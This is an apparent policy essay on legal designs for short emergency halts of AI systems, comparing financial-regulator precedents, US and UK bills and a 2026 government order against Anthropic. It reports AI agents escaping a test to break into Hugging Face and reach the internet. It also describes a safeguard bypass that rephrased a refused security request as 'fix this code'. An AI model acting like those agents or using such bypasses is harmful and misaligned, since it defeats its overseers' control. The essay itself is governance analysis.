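Congress has been cautious in extending how long the SEC's emergency orders can last. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2001) backed a bill to let them last 30 business days, and up to 90 calendar days in some circumstances. The present law limits them to 30 calendar days.

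### The short-selling ban of 2008

On 19 September 2008, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the SEC banned short selling in 799 financial stocks. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply, and officials feared that they were driving banks' share prices down. The order initially ran for ten business days, but the SEC extended it, and it ended on 8 October.

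Ekkehart Boehmer, Charles Jones and Xiaoyan Zhang later found that short selling fell by about 77% in the larger banned stocks, so the order achieved its immediate aim. But those stocks also became much more volatile and expensive to trade. Alessandro Beber and Marco Pagano compared bans around the world and found that they made shares harder to trade and slowed the market's response to news. The bans also failed to support prices, except possibly for US financial stocks, where the effect is hard to separate from that of the bank rescue the US government was announcing at the same time. That December, SEC chairman Christopher Cox said that the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits and that the Commission would not impose such a ban again.

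The SEC met its legal conditions and kept to its deadline, but still adopted a measure that its chairman came to regret. Conditions and deadlines can't ensure that an order is wise, but they can limit the damage if it is mistaken.

Researchers could reach these findings because countries imposed and lifted their bans on different dates and for different stocks. Halting every large AI developer at once would leave no unaffected group for comparison. An auditor could learn more about the harm the halt had caused if developers resumed work at different times, though the last to restart would object.

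### Imposing losses across borders

A mistaken Fed loan can cost taxpayers money, but the borrower wants the loan and usually repays it. A company that loses a week of computing cannot get that week back. The Fed's good financial record is therefore weak evidence that an emergency officer's mistakes would do little harm, and the SEC's experience in 2008 is a better guide.

Both American agencies also act within one legal system. The Fed supplies dollars abroad through agreements with other central banks, five of which have standing arrangements with it. An officer who orders a halt in another country cannot count on a willing partner. Requiring the host government's co-signature might be the only practical way to make the order binding there, but it would also let that government protect its own companies by refusing to sign.

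### What a co-signature costs

A co-signature prevents some false halts but also blocks some justified ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 alarms, ten of them real, an officer orders nine justified halts and about 50 false ones. Let *a* be the share of the justified orders that a co-signer approves in time, and *b* the share of the false ones that the co-signer also approves. If each halt costs *C*, and each justified one averts a loss of *L*, the co-signature is worth having when

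50 × (1 − *b*) × *C* > 9 × (1 − *a*) × *L*.

Halting the firm in the earlier example for a week costs about $0.96 billion. If the co-signer judges independently and approves 5% of false orders, requiring a co-signature saves about $46 billion by preventing false halts. If each justified halt averts $10 billion in losses, the requirement is worthwhile as long as the co-signer approves at least half of the justified orders in time.

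A six-hour halt costs only about $34 million, so preventing the same false halts saves about $1.6 billion. If a refusal prevents any early halt, the co-signer would have to approve more than 98% of justified orders to do more good than harm. A co-signer who always answers but recognizes only 90% of real dangers would therefore do more harm than good.

These figures support letting an officer order a halt alone for a few hours and requiring a co-signature to extend it. This assumes the co-signer reviews the evidence independently. A co-signer who approves whatever the officer sends prevents no false halts and still causes delay.

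The effect of requiring a second signature also depends on what happens when the co-signer does not respond. The Fed cannot start a programme until the Treasury Secretary approves it. Likewise, the SEC cannot suspend all trading until the President tells it that he or she does not disapprove. But the SEC's other emergency orders take effect without the President, who can cancel them later. This last arrangement suits the first hours of an AI halt because a co-signer who cannot be reached would not delay it. However, it gives the halted firm less protection, since computing stops before a second official has examined the order.

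Requiring whole institutions to agree makes delay more likely. Under the U.S. Code, regulators can guarantee financial firms' debts in a crisis only if two-thirds of the serving members of the Fed's Board and two-thirds of those of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation find that the guarantees are needed. Both bodies must also evaluate the evidence in writing. Such a procedure might suit a halt of several months, but for a halt of a few days it would bring back much of the delay that delegation was meant to remove.

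## What must be shown before a short halt is ordered

The *trigger* for a halt is the set of facts that the ordering officer and any required co-signers must find, and how certain they must be, before they issue the order. It has to settle whether harm must already have happened, how serious the harm must be, how closely the evidence must tie it to the computing that would stop, and why the full body cannot vote first.

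Perez's simplest example is the red button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it without proving anything, because the danger is visible and stopping is generally safe. Stopping the $50-billion-a-year AI firm in the earlier example would cost it more than $5 million an hour, and a bystander could seldom see the danger. An AI halt therefore needs a stricter trigger, but one an officer can still satisfy within hours.

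### Temporary restraining orders

American judges regularly order people to stop an activity without first hearing their side. Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal judge issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the person it binds, for instance to stop a company from destroying documents. Specific facts in a sworn statement must "clearly show" that the applicant will suffer immediate and irreparable injury before the other side can be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also describe in writing any efforts to notify the other side and explain why the judge should not require notice.

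The order must record the date and hour of issue, describe the injury and explain why the judge did not wait. It lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for a similar period for good cause and puts the reasons on the record. A longer extension needs the restrained party's consent. That party can ask the judge to lift the order on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows it.

To keep the restraining order in place, the applicant must seek a preliminary injunction, which can last until the trial ends. The court hears the request at the earliest possible time, and if the applicant does not pursue it at the hearing, the judge must lift the order. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the applicant must show that it will probably win the case and would probably suffer irreparable harm without an injunction. It must also show that the balance of hardship and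 the public interest favour an injunction.

Under Rule 65(b), a judge can issue a restraining order based on one side's sworn account before anyone has challenged it, but the account must still "clearly show" the threatened harm, which is a demanding standard. An AI emergency officer would also need to act on unchallenged evidence, since the logs may be incomplete and the developer may not have answered yet. But the officer would need to act at a lower probability of harm than most judges would accept, because the possible harm is so much larger than the harm from a short halt.

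### Why the standard should rise with time

In the earlier example, halting a large firm for a week cost about $0.96 billion and averted a $10 billion loss if the danger was real, so the danger had to be about 10% likely to justify the halt. A six-hour halt costs about $34 million, which would lower the threshold to about 0.3% if it averted the same loss. It will usually avert less, because a danger will rarely disappear in six hours. The main benefit of a short halt is time to investigate.

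Suppose that within six hours investigators correctly confirm 95% of real dangers and clear 90% of false alarms. The firm restarts if they clear it and stays halted for the rest of the week if they confirm the danger. In billions of dollars, the average results are:

- **Real danger:** a net gain of 0.95 × (10 − 0.96) − 0.05 × 0.034, or about 8.59.
- **False alarm:** a loss of 0.90 × 0.034 + 0.10 × 0.96, or about 0.127.

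The first halt is worthwhile if *p*, the probability that the danger is real, is above about 1.5%, because *p* × 8.59 is then greater than (1 − *p*) × 0.127. Justifying a week's halt from the start would require a probability more than six times as high.

An extension should require new evidence. Using the same figures, suppose the officer starts with a 1.5% probability that the danger is real, and investigators then report that it is. Bayes' theorem raises the probability to 0.015 × 0.95 / (0.015 × 0.95 + 0.985 × 0.10), or about 13%. Continuing the halt for the rest of the week requires about 9%, so it should continue. Without an investigation, the probability would still be 1.5%, and the firm should restart.

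A standard of "more likely than not" would be too strict even for the extension. It would end the halt at a probability of 13%, although continuing would avert an expected loss of $1.3 billion at a cost of about $0.93 billion. This reasoning assumes that investigators can learn something in six hours. If the developer withholds its logs, or nobody is free to read them, the short halt only postpones the decision.

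### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI bills of 2026 handle the trigger differently. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to cut off users, stop running a model or shut it down. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

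- An AI system causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend.
- It sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

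Events during structured testing do not count.

Requiring that the first kind of incident "has occurred" could delay a halt until it would prevent less harm. An official who expected a disaster would have to wait for the tenth death or for the damage to reach $100 million. The other three kinds require no harm, so the Secretary could treat them as early warnings. But the definition of lost control is broad enough to cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault. The main protection against a shutdown over something so minor is that the order must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.

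The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's finding. However, its rules on what companies must be technically able to do may provide for graduated measures, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its capabilities, when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. If Congress used the same words in the emergency power, the Secretary could order these milder measures before a covered incident occurred.

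A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the court has no deadline for ruling. A halt under this bill continues if the Secretary does nothing, unlike a restraining order, which expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it.

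The penalties may be too small to make companies obey. A company that defies an order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The firm in the earlier example earns about $137 million a day, so it could lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order, but that would take more time.

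The bill was introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, according to congressional records, and Perez noted in October that Congress had not enacted any federal system for stopping AI. Lieu's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. That may explain why the bill excludes structured testing, where the OpenAI agents' attack began.

### The UK amendment

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) is a proposal by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with 11 other MPs from several parties as sponsors. It would allow regulations to give a government minister, the Secretary of State, "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" three things:

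1. Somebody or something has compromised the security or operation of an important computer network.
2. An AI system that a data centre makes available to many people in the UK, or to essential services, caused or contributed to the compromise.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

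The minister must therefore point to something that has already gone wrong but need not wait for the catastrophe. The wording also allows for uncertainty twice, since the minister needs only reasonable grounds to believe in a reasonable likelihood. If the minister were 50% sure that an AI system had caused the compromise, and thought such a compromise had a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe, the combined probability would be 10%. The amendment gives no figures, so a court might or might not accept 10% as reasonable.

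Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister must give Parliament a report with reasons and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The amendment does not require a vote.

The High Court can cancel requirements and order compensation when the minister uses separate enforcement powers, such as closing premises or switching systems off because an operator may have committed an offence. The amendment does not expressly extend this to the original shutdown order. An operator that obeyed at once might have a weaker claim to compensation than one that waited for officials to switch its machines off. The operator that obeyed could still challenge the order under the general law on government decisions, but that law does not normally provide compensation just because a decision was unlawful.

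| | Restraining order under Rule 65(b) | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment NC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | Nothing yet, if serious injury is imminent | A covered incident | An AI system has helped to compromise a network |
| How serious | Immediate and irreparable injury | Ten deaths or $100 million, or one of three events with no minimum harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Standard of proof | Specific sworn facts that "clearly show" the injury | None stated | Reasonable grounds to believe |
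| Explanation | In the order itself | Report to Congress, with no deadline | Report to Parliament within seven days |
| Expiry | 14 days, unless extended | None | None |
| What must follow for it to continue | A full hearing | Nothing | Nothing, though the minister must seek a debate |

Neither AI text sets an expiry date for a halt or requires a vote to ratify it, so neither creates a provisional halt. Each would let one member of the government stop AI systems indefinitely, subject to later court rulings. Loose conditions for using that power are much harder to defend than loose conditions for a six-hour order.

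### The July intrusion under each test

The intrusion at Hugging Face is a difficult case for both texts. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, which resembled the US bill's definition of lost control. But the agents were taking part in a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied. That argument weakened on 8 July, when the agents reached the public internet. The bill defines red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, as testing in a controlled environment, but it leaves "other structured testing" undefined.

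An order must go to "the covered entity at issue". During the break-in, the Secretary could not have issued one because nobody had yet traced the agents to OpenAI. By 20 July, the Secretary could probably have found that a covered incident had occurred, but OpenAI stopped the tests that day anyway.

The US bill's reporting rule would not have revealed the danger in time either, because it gives a company 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. If the discovery on 5 July counted, OpenAI's report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

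The incident would probably not have met the UK test at any point. The agents were running in an internal test that OpenAI was not offering to British users or essential services. The minister would also have had to show that a break-in at an AI-sharing platform carried a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe. None of the published facts suggests that the agents were trying to attack a hospital or a power grid, though agents able to enter several of a company's computer clusters might have gone on to do so.

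A trigger modelled on Rule 65(b) would have worked better on 5 July, because an official could have recorded the specific fact that agents controlled an internal service. Imminent irreparable injury would have been harder to show, because nobody then knew that the agents would attack another company. A halt of a few hours would need a lower standard for showing imminent injury.

### From the Commons to the government's October clause

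MPs debated NC12 on 16 June together with many other amendments, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill went to the House of Lords the next day without NC12. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones then proposed a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) for 14 August. He called the powers a "vital safety net" in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

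His version keeps the standard of reasonable grounds and the seven-day report. It extends the duties to companies that deploy AI systems widely, as well as data-centre operators, and adds prison sentences of up to two years for breaking the rules on preparation and restarting. It still sets no expiry date and requires no vote. The revision also introduced a drafting mistake. The paragraph on court relief refers to powers under subsection (6), but in the new numbering subsection (6) contains only the criminal penalties. Parliament would have had to correct this for the protection to work as intended.

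The government rejected the idea in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC, it argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop the same system elsewhere. This objection concerns where the power would reach rather than when it could be used, and it is strongest when the system is hosted abroad. A shutdown could still help if the system was running in a British data centre or if British infrastructure depended on it.

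Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On the same day, the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) included government proposals with a much looser trigger than NC12. They would let a minister order an organization that provides an essential service to stop using a supplier's product if the minister considers that a risk to national security "arises or could arise" from it. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate.

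That power could cut a dangerous AI model off from an electricity company while leaving the model running. A low standard is easier to justify for such an order than for closing a data centre, because the company may be able to switch to another product. But the order could last much longer than six hours, so the cost could still grow large. The list also includes a rule that certain urgent regulations lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them. That rule would apply to regulations naming who can receive orders, not to the orders themselves.

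In October the UK government sought ways to gather evidence. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment of 19 October would help the government learn how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats. Detailed regulations and consultation would follow. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their models, and sanction those that refuse. She criticizes the government for introducing the powers so late, when the debate due on 26 October was likely to be the only real chance to examine them.

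Inspection powers could give a later halt order a stronger basis, although they do not themselves stop a model. A minister who already knows how a developer's systems work needs less time to interpret an alarm. The earlier calculation was based on investigators confirming or ruling out a danger within six hours, which is much more realistic if they do not first have to negotiate access.

### Powers already in force

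South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization already provides for an "emergency shutdown" of AI systems, as Perez notes. The head of a central government agency may request one when it is necessary to prevent urgent harm to a person's life or body, and the company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. A request can be made before anyone is hurt, and a threat to one person is enough, but the law would not cover an attack that threatened only money or data. Disputes over what counts as a good reason could also delay an urgent shutdown.

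Under Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect in March 2026, developers and suppliers must act urgently to fix, suspend or withdraw a system when a serious incident occurs. The authorities can also require its suspension or withdrawal "when necessary". That wording lets officials respond to an unfamiliar emergency, but a company would have little basis for arguing that they acted too soon.

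Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can order a provider to reduce a model's risks only if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The article does not attach that condition to withdrawal, although withdrawal is usually more drastic. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider, and it can fine providers that do not comply.

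Article 93 is poorly suited to the first hours of an emergency. Its strongest measures concern a model's availability on the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model from customers and keep running it internally. The article also sets no time limit on a restriction.

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping an AI system in only seven. None of the seven fully specifies how different actors should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when the system may run again. The US bill would fill part of that gap by requiring a halted company to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, which investigators would need to establish whether the alarm was justified.

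His own proposal starts with a duty to keep every point where someone could halt an agentic system ready for use. He would add emergency authority over infrastructure, so that officials need not rely on the developer alone, and would give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence. He also wants safeguards for when a stop fails. Infrastructure powers would have been useful against an agent whose developer nobody could identify, if officials could trace the agent to a data centre or cloud provider.

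### A trigger for the first six hours

Combining the useful parts of these texts gives a rule that an officer could apply quickly. The officer could order a halt of up to six hours if facts recorded in the order give reasonable grounds to believe that:

1. an AI system is acting outside its operator's control, or is about to, whether in testing or in use;
2. it could cause severe harm before the full body can vote;
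3. the halt would reduce that harm, and no narrower measure would do so in time.

The requirement for recorded facts matters most because the probability needed is so low. The officer has to cite facts such as a stolen password, a disabled monitor or an unexplained connection to the internet, and so cannot halt a company based on a hypothetical scenario alone. Anyone who has such facts should be able to submit them. Under Rule 65(b) they usually come from the person facing the injury, and in July Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did.

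"Reasonable grounds" will still mean different things to different officers. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent found in 1951 that colleagues who had agreed to write "serious possibility" in an intelligence estimate had meant odds from about 20% to 80%. Putting a percentage in the law would remove the ambiguity but suggest false precision. The full body's advance plans could instead include worked examples showing which facts would justify a six-hour halt, which would justify a week-long one and which would not justify a halt.

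To extend the halt, the standing committee should have to make a firmer finding, based on what investigators have learned since the order. In the example, that means a probability of about 9%, which the law might call a substantial risk. If the investigators have learned nothing, the committee should let the firm restart unless the developer has obstructed them. Without that exception, a developer would have an incentive to hide its logs to end the halt.

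The officer can also be less certain about the source of an attack when ordering a very short halt. Suppose the officer knows that the source is one of four equally large firms but not which one. Halting all four for six hours would cost about $137 million, which would be worthwhile if the halt had at least a 1.4% or so chance of letting investigators find the source and avert a $10 billion loss. Halting all four for a week would require a chance of about 38%. The officer could also pause the firms one at a time and watch whether the attack stopped. But if the attacking agent had left software running on the victim's machines, the attack might continue while the firm it came from was paused, making that firm look innocent.

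## Choosing what to stop and bringing it back

Once an officer has grounds for a halt, the order has to specify what stops. It could cover one training run, one model, one company, every chip of a certain type or all large-scale AI computing. A wider order is more likely to include the source of the danger, but it also stops more unrelated work.

| What stops | Who must act | Likely speed | What else stops | How easily it restarts |
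|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run or test | The developer's staff | Minutes, once they know which run it is | Little, if the run has its own chips | Easily, from a saved state |
| One model | The developer and every cloud service that offers the model | Hours, if there are no copies elsewhere | Products built on that model | Quickly, though some customers may have left |
| One company | The company and the firms that rent chips to it | Hours for public services, days for internal work | All its products, including those that hospitals and banks use | In stages, over days |
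| One class of chip | Every owner of those chips | Days or weeks, because chips have no common switch | Unrelated work on the same chips, such as weather forecasting | Slowly, site by site |
| Everything | Governments and data-centre owners in many countries | Unknown | Fraud checks on payments, hospital software and AI security tools | Slowest, with many services competing to restart first |

The speed estimates are rough because few such halts have happened. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from customers within five hours of receiving a government letter. In July OpenAI needed nine days to find and shut down every version of the model family behind the Hugging Face attack, even though the models were its own.

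A wider order is justified if the extra chance of stopping the danger outweighs the extra disruption. Let *s*₁ be the probability that a narrow order stops a real danger and *c*₁ the harm from the disruption it causes, and let *s*₂ and *c*₂ be the same figures for a wider order. As before, *p* is the probability that the danger is real and *L* the loss it would cause. The officer should choose the wider order when *p* × *L* × (*s*₂ − *s*₁) is greater than *c*₂ − *c*₁.

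Suppose a six-hour halt of one model costs $5 million and, if the danger is real, has a 60% chance of preventing a $10 billion loss. Halting the whole company costs $34 million and raises that chance to 90%, so it is the better choice if the danger is more than about 1% likely. Halting every large developer might raise the chance to 95% but cost $1 billion. The extra five percentage points are worth at most $500 million, less than the additional $966 million cost, so the officer should halt only the one company even if the danger is certain.

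Halting all AI compute could also shut down AI systems used for defense. OpenAI's public statement on the July attack, which Perez quotes, credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the intrusion. An order to stop all AI computing that weekend might have switched off those agents too.

### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that redirected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It released Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

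Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

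The two sides disagree about what happened the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A company source said Anthropic got a call at 1 p.m. Washington time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. The written order arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access by about 10 p.m. The 90-minute deadline therefore seems to have applied to the spoken demand, and the models stayed online for about nine hours after the call.

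In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

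Lutnick seems to have intended a full withdrawal. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that evening that the company could no longer offer the model, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The Commerce Department has broad powers over exports but no general power to close an AI service, which may explain why the withdrawal took the form of a rule about foreigners.

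An emergency officer could avoid such confusion by stating the intended effect of an order, such as "no customer may use this model". If the officer wants to stop only some users, the officer could find out in a short call to the operator's engineers whether they can tell those users from the rest.

### The government's case and Anthropic's objections

Officials argued that the bypass gave the public access to the hacking abilities they feared in Mythos. They also blamed Anthropic's response. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to address the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said officials gave no details in the first call.

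In July the head of US export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed other departments had not formally reviewed it. Letters of this kind do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that this didn't justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

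Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who described the method. The researchers asked Fable to review some code for security problems, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts that test the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the model produced working attack code for one flaw. Every other model that Anthropic tested could do the same, including some much weaker ones.

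The best argument for the government is that a safeguard that fails on a harmless task may also fail on a dangerous one. thezvi suggests testing this on real software with a flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot, to see whether the same bypass lets testers exploit it with Fable. The bypass might have justified a pause of a day or two to run such a test, but it was much weaker grounds for an order with no end date.

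### What the order lacked

The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary even in the private letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. Officials could have described the type of risk without explaining how to exploit the bypass, which they may have wanted to keep secret.

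The letter cited two legal grounds. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies them as a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. The firm considered it novel to treat remote use of a model as an export, because the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software did not count as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

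The order applied "until further notice". Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but did not describe the danger, so Anthropic could not tell from the letter what repair would satisfy him. Press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite suggest that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no AI model has.

Those harmed included people who were trying to prevent cyberattacks. On 14 June, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), they complained that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". The State of AI reports that the two models also disappeared overnight from company systems in finance, healthcare and infrastructure. Those customers could fall back on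 Anthropic's other models, which kept running, but an order against the whole company would have removed those too.

### Exempting hospitals, payments and security teams

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he exempted a list of organizations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. The exemption covered only Mythos, and he kept the right to change the list "at any time".

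Anthropic could apply this exemption because it knows which organizations hold its accounts, even though it doesn't know each user's nationality. An exemption for hospitals would work only if operators had already marked which accounts belong to hospitals. The June list took two weeks to appear, but a full body for AI compute could keep a register of exempt accounts in advance, with entries for emergency services, payment networks and security teams.

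The register should also record which model each organization could use instead. If a hospital depends on the suspect model, exempting the hospital would leave that model running. Switching the hospital to another model would be safer, but could introduce medical errors unless its staff have already tested the replacement.

Exempt work is hardest to separate when it shares chips with everything else. If operators kept, say, 5% of their chips in a separate pool for essential services, an officer could halt the other 95% without sorting individual requests. Operators would pay for some idle capacity, and investigators would have to check that the suspect system had not reached the pool. An all-or-nothing scheme like Buterin's cannot allow these exemptions.

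Security teams need powerful models most during an AI attack, but a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. An exemption limited to named organizations, with individual logins and full records of use, is easier to justify than one for anyone who claims to do security work.

### Slowing a system without shutting it down

Cutting a system's internet access is often the best first step. It stops an agent from reaching new victims or copying itself elsewhere, and work inside the system can continue or pause. But it fails if the agent controls another connection that nobody has noticed.

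An operator can also restrict the links between chips, which Barnett and colleagues list among data-centre controls. Small groups of chips can answer customers' requests without constant contact with the rest, so slowing the links between groups could stop a large training run while leaving many services online.

Throttling, or reducing the compute a system receives, slows the system only if compute limits its speed. At a tenth of the speed, the July agents' 13-hour spread through Hugging Face's clusters would have taken about five days. But agents spend much of their time waiting for other computers to respond, and a slowed agent can still use a stolen password. Throttling is therefore better suited to a training run approaching a dangerous ability than to an attack already under way.

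Stopping a training run loses little of the work already done, because developers regularly save the run's state and can resume from the last save. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each and saves its state every hour. A sudden stop loses half an hour of work on average, worth about $100,000. Each hour the chips sit idle costs another $200,000. The saved state is also a copy of a possibly dangerous model, so the order should name who may open it.

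Investigators need other records too. Cutting the power erases a machine's working memory, which may show what an agent was doing when it stopped. If there is time, staff should disconnect the machine from the network, copy its memory and logs, and then shut it down. Outside investigators of the July attack were able to count more than 70,000 messages between the agents only because the records had survived.

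If a halt covers many large sites, shutting them down suddenly could harm the electricity supply. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to their own backup power almost at once. Grid operators had to intervene to bring the voltage back down, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have about ten times that capacity, although they are spread over many grids. Unless the danger that prompted the halt is immediate, sites on the same grid should shut down one after another and restart the same way.

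### A restart in stages

Anthropic's models returned in three steps. The organizations on Lutnick's list regained Mythos after 26 June. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) records that Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

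Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more innocent coding requests, which still inconveniences users. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Those commitments may be useful, but they go well beyond repairing the fault. If an officer sets the conditions for a restart only after the halt has begun, the company has to negotiate while it is losing money.

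In July, agents reached the public internet the day after OpenAI resumed its tests, which shows the danger of restarting too early. It would be safer for someone outside the company to try to reproduce the original fault before work resumes. The system could then run in isolation, open to a small group of customers, and finally open to everyone. An order could set out these steps from the start so that the company can begin repairs immediately.

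Each stage has to last long enough for the fault to reappear. If a fault occurs at random once every ten hours on average, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 hours. A day without faults is therefore weak evidence that a repair has worked. Testers could run 100 copies at once for those 30 hours and collect 3,000 hours of running time, which would probably reveal a fault that occurs once every 1,000 hours. This would not help if the system behaves differently when it detects a test.

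### How ready the hardware is

In late 2026, the practical way to halt AI computing is still to tell the companies that run the models or own the data centres to stop. R Street, a think tank that criticized the June order, argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. A company's login system can also act as a chokepoint for a model it hosts, but not for weights that anyone can download.

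Chip-level halts are much further away. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which chips need a licence to keep working, and caps on how much computing a chip may do. They acknowledge that not all mechanisms that involve hardware changes are ready for use. Barnett and colleagues judged that software restricting what chips may run is no readier than hardware controls, and warned that it may be easier to evade.

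Location checks are closer to being ready for use. One method sends a chip a coded question from a server at a known place and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. The method can show that a chip is not in a distant country, but an officer would still need a register to find the building the chip is in.

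The US Congress is now close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling chips to China, dates from May 2025. A version cleared a House committee in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add it to the annual defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

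The bill would help an officer find chips but not stop them. It concerns exports, so it would not cover the many large sites in the United States. An August 2025 text from the House Rules Committee (2025) would let the requirement start up to a year after enactment.

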